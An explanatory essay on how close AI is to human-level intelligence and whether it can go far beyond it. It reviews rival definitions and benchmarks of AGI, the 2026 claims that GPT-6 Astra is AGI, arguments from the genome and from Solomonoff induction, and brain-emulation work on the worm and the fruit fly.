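# How Close AI Is to Human-Level Intelligence, and Whether It Can Go Far Beyond It

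## The two questions, and how human and machine intelligence are compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is a computer system that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least about as well as a typical adult. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all of these tasks. Human-level machines have been a goal of AI research since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and many of the largest AI companies now hope to build one within about ten years. Researchers disagree about how close such machines are and what could come afterwards.

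The distance question is how much people must still discover or build before human-level AI exists. The ceiling question is whether machine intelligence must level off near the human level, and if not, where it would. Answering one doesn't settle the other, because they depend on different facts. The distance depends on what present methods lack, while a ceiling would have to come from a limit that applies to every possible machine, such as one from physics or mathematics.

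So there are four possible combinations of answers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, come closest to "near and uncapped". They think human-level AI may be possible within a decade, though it could take longer. They also think AI is unlikely to plateau around human intelligence, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness leans towards "far and uncapped". He objects, in an interview with Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. Bach gives no date, so "far" is an interpretation of his objection, not a forecast.

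The best-known capped view is that of François Chollet, who designed a widely used set of abstract puzzles for testing AI. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes a post in which Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is between the experience a learner gets and the new situations it can then handle. As Towell reads him, Chollet thinks humans are already close to the bound, which leaves machines little to gain except speed, memory and the like. This argument is only about the ceiling, so someone who accepts it could hold "near and capped" if they think a few more advances will suffice to reach human level, or "far and capped" if they think human cognition is still too poorly understood to copy.

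### The systems in question

The distance question is mostly about large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and its developers begin by training it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. To continue a page of chemistry well, the network has to learn a good deal of chemistry as well as grammar. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, therefore suggests to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that people are different, since some who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music.

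Developers then usually train the model further with rewards. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps. It might run software, read the output and use it to choose its next action, whereas a simple chatbot returns one reply.

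Progress in such systems comes from more computing power and from better methods of using it. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the calculation, adopting it triples a data centre's effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply together the trends in hardware, spending and algorithms and estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They do not claim to know how much ability each tenfold increase adds. Ability might grow in proportion to effective compute, or each further step of the same size might require ten times as much effective compute as the last.

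### Setting the bars

Much of the public argument about AGI is about what the term means. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester also criticizes Marcus, saying that several of the ten requirements he has set for AGI in a bet look more like requirements for superintelligence.

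Genewein and colleagues set the thresholds for AGI and ASI very far apart. Their AGI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their ASI reliably outperforms a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so perhaps ten times faster. Such a group is roughly equivalent to a whole research field or a large corporation. The experts may use only the technology and books of 2010, because better tools make people more capable and would otherwise keep raising the human standard. Without a cut-off date, the experts could in principle even build a superintelligence first and use it to solve the problem.

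These bars are far apart. A system that matched experts in every field but surpassed them in none would know far more than any living person, yet still fall short of the upper bar. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system would arguably be superintelligent in some sense.

An earlier scheme has more steps. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper on "levels of AGI" also from Google DeepMind, reviewed nine existing definitions and drew principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, they argue, and leave aside how it does it or whether it is conscious. It should cover cognitive tasks, including the learning of new skills, but need not include physical ones. And a system that can do the work should count even if nobody has put it to use. They then rate systems on performance and on generality:

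| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems, as of 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
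| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

Several rival definitions of AGI correspond to different rows of this table. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI, a claim Morris and colleagues place at the "Emerging" level. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues place nearer "Virtuoso". The "Superhuman" level is easier to reach than Genewein and colleagues' ASI, because a system only has to outperform each human individually.

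The percentiles also need careful reading because they refer only to adults who have the skill in question. English writing, for example, is measured against people who are literate and fluent in English. Genewein and colleagues treat their median human as equivalent to "Competent", but on a task like calculus, the median adult who knows calculus is a much higher standard than the median adult.

Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks make up the general column or what share of them a system must pass. They guessed only that the share would be very high and probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, reports a further criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that generality comes in degrees, but the table has only two columns for it. They offer a graded scale instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), and one of its steps is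 mastery of most human cognitive domains. Google DeepMind has since begun to specify the tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the human abilities an AGI should match, and Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the tests in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed over a century by analyzing which test results correlate. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

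| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

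The 30-point rise took about two years. These results are from 2025. In August 2026, the site where Hendrycks and colleagues present them still showed only these two models, although much stronger ones had come out.

Some of the scores depend heavily on the choice of tests. Both models read, write and do arithmetic quickly but scored only 3 for speed, because the other seven speed tests involve tasks such as reacting to an image or moving a mouse pointer. Equal weighting is a more serious problem. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent at all, however well it scores on other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90 and still be functionally amnesiac, so they recommend publishing the individual scores along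 with the total.

Two years earlier, Morris and colleagues had also questioned whether tests that psychologists designed for people measure the same thing in a computer. A person who can repeat a long list of digits probably has a good working memory in general, but a machine that can do so may not. For Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100 represents an adult who has mastered all ten areas, which they distinguish from merely having a college degree. Many typical adults would presumably score lower.

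### A measure that does not start from people

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
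- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that gives, in the same way, the probability of what the agent observes next and of the reward that comes with it. Chess, a maze and a school exam all fit this description.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter admit only environments where the total cannot exceed 1.
- $E$ is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and $\sum$ means that one adds up the results over all of them.
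- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter want to reward the use of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

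Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on this measure because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

Nobody can compute the score, however. Being sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Running them all does not work, because some never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify which ones. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this halting problem as the reason that $K$, and therefore the whole measure, is incomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a substitute that can be used to test real programs.

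*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes two further objections. The first is that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those below that level determine nearly the entire score. The second is that the length of a program depends on the choice of reference machine, which is in effect the programming language. Legg and Hutter answer that changing the machine alters $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable choice. But the weights are exponential in $K$, so a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

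AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer can run exactly, has the highest possible score on this measure. Genewein and colleagues use the measure loosely, to support the view that intelligence is a continuum ending at AIXI, with AGI and ASI as two regions on it. Nobody can calculate where humans stand on that continuum, so the formula cannot settle the disagreement between Chollet, who puts humans near the limit, and the AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel, who tells Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

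### Uneven abilities

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories. One item it failed was similar to recalling who came to visit yesterday, which a four-year-old who cannot add fractions can do. Researchers call such an uneven profile "jagged". The unevenness is extreme in specialised programs. A chess program can only play chess, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists chess, along with Go, shogi and protein structure prediction, as tasks at which AI is convincingly superhuman.

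General systems are less lopsided but still uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several models, including two from Google's Gemini 3 family. Language, factual memory and social cognition were among the strongest, while planning and object permanence were among the weakest. Object permanence is the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, which children acquire as infants. The order was much the same across models, which suggests that the unevenness comes from how developers build these systems rather than from the quirks of one product.

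Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, conclude that no single scale can rank humans and machines. Any overall score needs weights for the different kinds of task, and for every plausible set of weights, another that is about as plausible gives a very different result. They add that the usual choice favours what humans happen to be good at, whereas humans would do badly on a test designed by dolphins. On their view, therefore, neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score shows whether a system has general intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point.

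These arguments count against a precise threshold, but the comparison is still meaningful because there are clear cases on either side. Deep Blue was not a human-level intelligence, and a system that beat most adults at every cognitive task anyone could think of would be at least that. Morris and colleagues observe that finding tasks people can typically do and a system cannot do adequately can show that the system falls short of a given level, though they would not require success at every task. Human level is better thought of as a range, which a system enters when its first abilities pass those of a typical adult and leaves when its last ones do. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks because today's models already are. The date of "human-level AI" then depends on the abilities that take longest to reach that level, and two people who agree on every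 test result can still put the date years apart if they disagree about which abilities matter.

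## The case that human-level AI is at most a few advances away

People who think human-level AI is close tend to have a short list of what is missing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave Kantrowitz (2026) such a list in January, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. He thought "one or two more big breakthroughs" might be necessary. One item on his list was continual learning, in which a system keeps and builds on new knowledge during use, without a separate training run. The others were better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the text a model can take into account at once), and better long-term reasoning and planning. One or two breakthroughs could cover this list only if at least one of them supplied several items. Hassabis thought it possible, but less likely, that scaling up existing ideas would be enough.

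Hassabis is counting the advances needed to reach AGI, which he defines as a system with every cognitive ability that any human has shown, including the ability to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He also requires physical skill. A system that only had to match a typical adult might need fewer advances.

In October 2026 Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away, down from his estimate of three to five earlier that year. He saw hard problems ahead but no insurmountable ones, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) attributes his confidence partly to progress in autonomous agents. Neither article gives a new number of breakthroughs, and the obstacles 24matins lists (continual learning, memory and reasoning) come from a talk in April.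 Hassabis had named much the same obstacles in January 2025 (reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory), although his predicted date has changed considerably since then.

At a World Economic Forum session with Hassabis in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he expected models that write code and do AI research to speed up the development of their successors. Chip manufacturing and training runs would still take time, but he found it hard to see how the whole process could take longer than a few years. If he is right, the number of missing advances matters less, because AI systems would do much of the work of finding them.

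### The claim that nothing is missing

OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, in spring 2026, that the debate about how far text models can go was over: "it is going to go to AGI". Before GPT-6 Astra launched in September, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that at the launch Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. At the launch briefing he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes as a sign that the term now serves marketing.

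Jensen Huang's post that AGI had arrived was his second such announcement of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026), which suspects that he was mainly selling chips both times. Huang does have an obvious interest in selling them, and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that his post mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia processors on which OpenAI trained Astra.

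AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, test or threshold. The strongest evidence available to them was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive worlds in which the player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

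Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the test covers only one part of intelligence. He said he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge the claim by. Her objection applies equally to confident claims that Astra falls short.

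A more careful version of the claim had appeared in *Nature* in February. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), specialists in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They start from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in written conversation. Machines can now do this. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a model at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a human character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

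The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) replies that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A ten-year-old has general intelligence, since she can turn her mind to almost anything, but she falls short of AGI because there are many cognitive tasks she cannot do as well as an adult. Current systems could therefore have general intelligence, as Chen and colleagues claim, and still lack every item on Hassabis's list.

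### The brain and the size of its blueprint

One reason to think that few pieces are missing comes from biology. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible with little power. The instructions for growing a brain are also short.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome contains at most 775 megabytes of information. Much of the genome probably does nothing useful. *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (Christmas, Kaplow et al., 2023) found that at least 332 million bases have changed unusually slowly over evolutionary time, which suggests that mutations there do harm. At two bits each, these bases come to 83 megabytes.

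Those 83 megabytes have to cover the whole body, including the liver and the immune system. If half of them concern the brain, which is only a guess, about 40 megabytes must cover instincts, reflexes and the upkeep of brain cells as well as any general learning algorithm. The futurist Ray Kurzweil did a similar calculation in 2010 and got 25 megabytes for the brain, which he compared to a million lines of code. That is a large program, but companies maintain many larger ones today.

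The biologist PZ Myers replied to Kurzweil that the genome is not the program. DNA does nothing unless a cell reads it, and the effects of the resulting proteins depend on how they fold, which other molecules they meet and what the neighbouring cells are doing. A similar objection to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. A cell is a machine extremely well suited to growing animals, so instructions that take 40 megabytes for a cell could take far more on a computer. How much more is unclear. Simulating the chemistry of development would take an enormous amount of extra code, but an engineer who only wanted the finished learning algorithm could leave out nearly all of it.

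In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that the genome contains rules for wiring the brain rather than a list of its connections. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". But a rule as short as "connect each cell to its nearest neighbours" can specify billions of connections, so the genome can still give animals innate abilities. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt without lessons.

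Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) later tested the idea in artificial networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, they trained a small network to generate the connections of a much larger one. They compressed standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the regenerated networks sometimes performed almost as well before any training as the originals did after it. So a small genome could encode a great deal of innate ability. If evolution supplied much of what a child needs to learn quickly, then a child's fast learning is not evidence for a simple general method, and engineers may have to repeat a search that took hundreds of millions of years.

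The cortex gives some reason to think that intelligence doesn't require many separate mechanisms. This folded outer sheet of the brain, on which perception, language and planning depend, looks much the same all over. In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every patch of it performs the same basic operation, and that regions differ mainly in what they connect to. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested something close to this in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000). They rerouted nerves in newborn ferrets so that signals from one eye reached the brain's hearing region, and the grown animals responded to those signals as light. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex helps with reading Braille. Still, the rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones, and cortical regions do differ in cell density and layering.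 The experiments show that one piece of tissue can take on another's job, but they don't show whether the operation it performs is simple.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the core of human intelligence is fairly simple. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that people invented farming, science and spaceflight with brains that evolution never selected for those purposes, and with no earlier civilisation to copy from. He infers that the brain, mainly the cortex, uses a single powerful learning method that nobody has discovered yet. He accepts that evolution also built in a lot, but places most of it in the brainstem and hypothalamus, which supply drives such as hunger and curiosity. He thinks large language models lack the core method and will not reach human level by being made larger, but that once researchers find it, a small group with modest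 computing power could reach human level quickly.

Byrnes therefore also believes that few advances are missing, but the one he names would replace large language models, whereas Hassabis is sure that they will be part of the final system. The genome's small size doesn't show which of them is right. It also doesn't show how soon the missing advances will come, because short algorithms can be hard to find. The central code of a modern language model fits in a few hundred lines, and researchers needed decades to arrive at it.

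### What a perfect predictor could do

Another argument for Hassabis's view over Byrnes's is that predicting text is a special case of something fully general, so current training needs additions rather than a replacement.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor. It considers every process that a computer could simulate, gives each one a weight that shrinks with the length of its description, and mixes their predictions:

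$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x)$$

- $x$ is a sequence of bits, such as a text in digital form.
- $\nu$ is one possible process that could have produced it, and $\nu(x)$ is the probability that this process gives to $x$.
- $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, so the weights are the same as in Legg and Hutter's formula.
- $\xi(x)$ is the predictor's own probability for $x$.

As the bits arrive, processes that predicted them badly lose influence and those that predicted them well gain it. Solomonoff proved in *Complexity-Based Induction Systems* (1978) how fast this works. If the true process is $\mu$, take the gap at each step between the predictor's probability for the next bit and the true one, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over an endless sequence, is at most

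$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu).$$

For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347. Each gap of more than ten percentage points adds at least 0.01 to that total, so the predictor should make fewer than 35,000 errors that large, however long it runs. It doesn't need to know in advance what kind of process it faces.

A language model also gives probabilities for what comes next, and its training penalises it for giving a low probability to what came. It can do well on a small, uniform set of texts by memorising them, but if the data are varied enough, memorising fails and the model does better by working out from the earlier part of a sequence what kind of process is producing it. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this variety to an extreme by training neural networks on the output of randomly generated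 programs. Their results suggest that ordinary networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data.

The idealised agent AIXI combines a universal predictor with a planner that picks the actions with the best predicted rewards. If language models are a rough version of the predictor, the main things they lack are a planner and a way to keep learning, which is close to Hassabis's list.

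Google DeepMind treats this as an open question. Genewein and colleagues call the ideal endpoint theoretically well understood but think progress under the current paradigm may equally well hit its "natural" limits by the end of the decade. They note that simple scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more computing power, sometimes break down. They also list a paradigm change as one possible route from AGI to superintelligence. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that the only debate in his mind was whether large models are "a key component or the only component" of AGI.

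A deeper problem is that Solomonoff's theorem limits how many errors the ideal predictor makes, but not how much computation it needs. The predictor has to consider every possible program, which no computer can do. For example, a good cipher can turn a 128-bit key into an endless stream of bits that looks random. Because a short program generates the stream, the ideal predictor would soon forecast it almost perfectly. A program that a real computer could run would do no better than a coin toss, because finding the key would take longer than the age of the universe. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a network trained with a practical amount of computation will succeed.

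The human world is not all as hard to predict as a cipher, since brains learn to predict a lot of it on 20 watts. But the brain may use ways of learning that present training would never find, so its success doesn't show that AI trained with present methods can do the same.

### Gaps that closed without new theory

Larger models with somewhat different training have often acquired abilities that critics of AI said would require a new understanding of the mind. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test of one such ability, common sense, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). One item says that a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and asks what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so grammar doesn't help. By 2019 a language model answered 90% of the original questions correctly. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues suspected that it was relying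 on accidental clues in the questions, and built a larger and harder set in *WinoGrande* (2019). The best model got 79% on that set, and people got 94%. Four years later GPT-4 reached 87.5%, although nobody had produced a theory of common sense in the meantime.

Multi-step reasoning followed a similar course. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave school arithmetic problems to a Google model, which solved 18% of them. It solved 57% when they added eight examples with written-out working to its instructions and changed nothing else. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model mainly through reinforcement learning, a decades-old method, by rewarding correct final answers. The model's score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

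Brockman makes the same argument about memory. He told Stratechery that a model with a shorter context that writes notes to itself in a scratchpad "goes unreasonably far", though two years ago people would have said that models needed extremely long contexts. He considers it a detail whether memory sits in the notes or in the network's own adjustable numbers. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 give him some support. The same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%, and the difference came from the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers during a test.

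This is a good reason to doubt claims that a particular gap can't close without a new theory, but a weaker reason to think that all the remaining gaps will close soon, because the easiest ones presumably closed first. GPT-4 scored zero on storing long-term memories, and that ability is still on Hassabis's list.

Hassabis also disagrees with Brockman about what would count as closing it. He told Kantrowitz that keeping a user's data in the context window is not enough, and that ideally the model itself would change with experience. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's address or why yesterday's program crashed, but less well for skills, such as playing the violin. Google DeepMind has built systems that improve their own networks through practice, such as AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess from scratch. But games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and Hassabis says it remains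 to be seen whether the same techniques will work in "the messy real world".

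## The case that human cognition is too poorly understood to say how far away it is

Hassabis's figure of one or two breakthroughs holds only if his list of missing abilities is complete, and sceptics doubt that anyone could know that it is. Researchers base such lists on failures they have noticed, so a system that overcame all of them might still fail in ways nobody had thought to test. One item on a list can also take many discoveries. In 1993 Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton published a learning method for something like hierarchical planning, which Hassabis still named as a gap in January 2025.

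An engineer can count the spans a half-built bridge still needs because there is a drawing of the finished bridge. Nobody has a comparable account of human cognition, the only undisputed example of human-level intelligence. The sceptics' strongest argument is that any estimate of the number of steps remaining is a guess, whether it is two or two hundred. This is a more modest claim than that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, and it is harder to refute.

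Small animals are the best test of how much neuroscientists understand, because the data on them are far more complete than the data on people.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons by the usual count. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986, after some 15 years of tracing neurons through electron microscope images. An ordinary computer can run a simulation of that size, yet simulations reproduce only a few of the worm's behaviours, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

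A real worm crawls, reverses, sleeps, searches for food and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm. OpenWorm, a community project begun in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, but signals run only from its neurons to its body. In BAAIWorm, from 2024, signals also run from the body back to the neurons. It models 136 of the neurons and 96 muscles, and its simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Its builders checked their models of single neurons against electrical measurements from only five cells. They then adjusted the connections until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms.

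A connectome records which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another. It also misses chemical signals that travel outside those connections. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm C. elegans one at a time and watched how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the responses often differed from what the wiring suggested. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, which are signalling chemicals that can travel this way, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them.

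Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms, without modeling the worms' biology. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting it two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Some of this reflects limited effort rather than the difficulty of the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Copying an animal neuron by neuron is also a stricter goal than understanding the principles by which it works. Still, researchers have had a worm's wiring diagram for forty years and do not know which further details a faithful simulation needs, so they cannot say how many steps remain even for that animal.

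### The fruit fly

The fly has given more encouraging results. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated its whole brain with a very simple model. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and made the strength of each connection proportional to its number of synapses, the contacts between neurons. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired, as it does in a living fly.

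Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put a similar model, with 172,433 neurons and no training, into a simulated fly body. The fly walked around obstacles and reached 95% of the 32 odour sources in nine arenas. The particular wiring matters a great deal, because the fly reached 18% when they shuffled which neurons connected to which while keeping each neuron's number of connections.

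But the wiring produced only part of the fly's behaviour. The network set how strongly the fly should approach or avoid the odour, a hand-written rule turned the difference in smell between left and right into a turn, and the body model supplied the walking movements. Minnick and colleagues also tested the network without the simulated body, on 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and seven passed. The escape neuron, for example, failed to drive the jump muscle because the connectome omits an electrical junction that helps link them in a living fly. Any odour also activated about 68% of the cells that store odour memories, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies, until the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15% of its strength.

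Leaving the network untrained was important because training can hide a bad brain model. In March 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of it controlling a virtual body. About two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington posted results from a project her team had begun in December. They had attached the *worm's* connectome to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train the link between them. That fly also walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy". Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found a similar problem with most of the fly-brain videos that spread online that September. In the video his title refers to, the fly plays a rhythm game while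 barely using what it sees.

Even a perfect model of a fly might not reveal much about people. Fly brains are wired in much the same way from one fly to the next, and Mineault points out that this wiring determines what they do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does comes from learning. A map of an adult human cortex would therefore show the results of decades of learning but not the rule that produced them. No such map exists, and the largest piece of human brain reconstructed at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

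### How the cortex learns

When a tennis player misses a serve, only a few of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections should change. Working out which ones is called the credit assignment problem. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation. The training program measures the error in the network's output, works backwards layer by layer to calculate how much a small change in each connection would have reduced that error, and adjusts the connections accordingly.

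*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives three standard reasons, taken from Whittington and Bogacz, for doubting that the cortex does this. First, a synapse would need information about errors that arise far downstream of it. Second, the error signal would have to travel back along connections exactly as strong as the forward ones, and nobody knows what would keep the two matched. Third, the calculation needs outputs that vary smoothly, whereas cortical neurons fire all-or-nothing spikes.

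Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) write in the introduction to *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* that how the brain works out what each neuron should change during learning "remains unknown", but their experiment gives a clue. They chose two groups of four or five neurons in the cortex of each of six mice. A computer rotated a striped pattern according to the difference in activity between the groups, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached a target angle. This setup let the researchers know exactly what each neuron should do, which is normally impossible. As the error shrank, signals in the outer branches of the neurons grew stronger in one group and weaker in the other, whereas a single signal broadcast to the whole region would have pushed both groups the same way. Suppressing these signals impaired learning. The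 cortex therefore seems to send teaching signals tailored to individual neurons, though the researchers do not yet know where the signals come from or whether they directly change the synapses.

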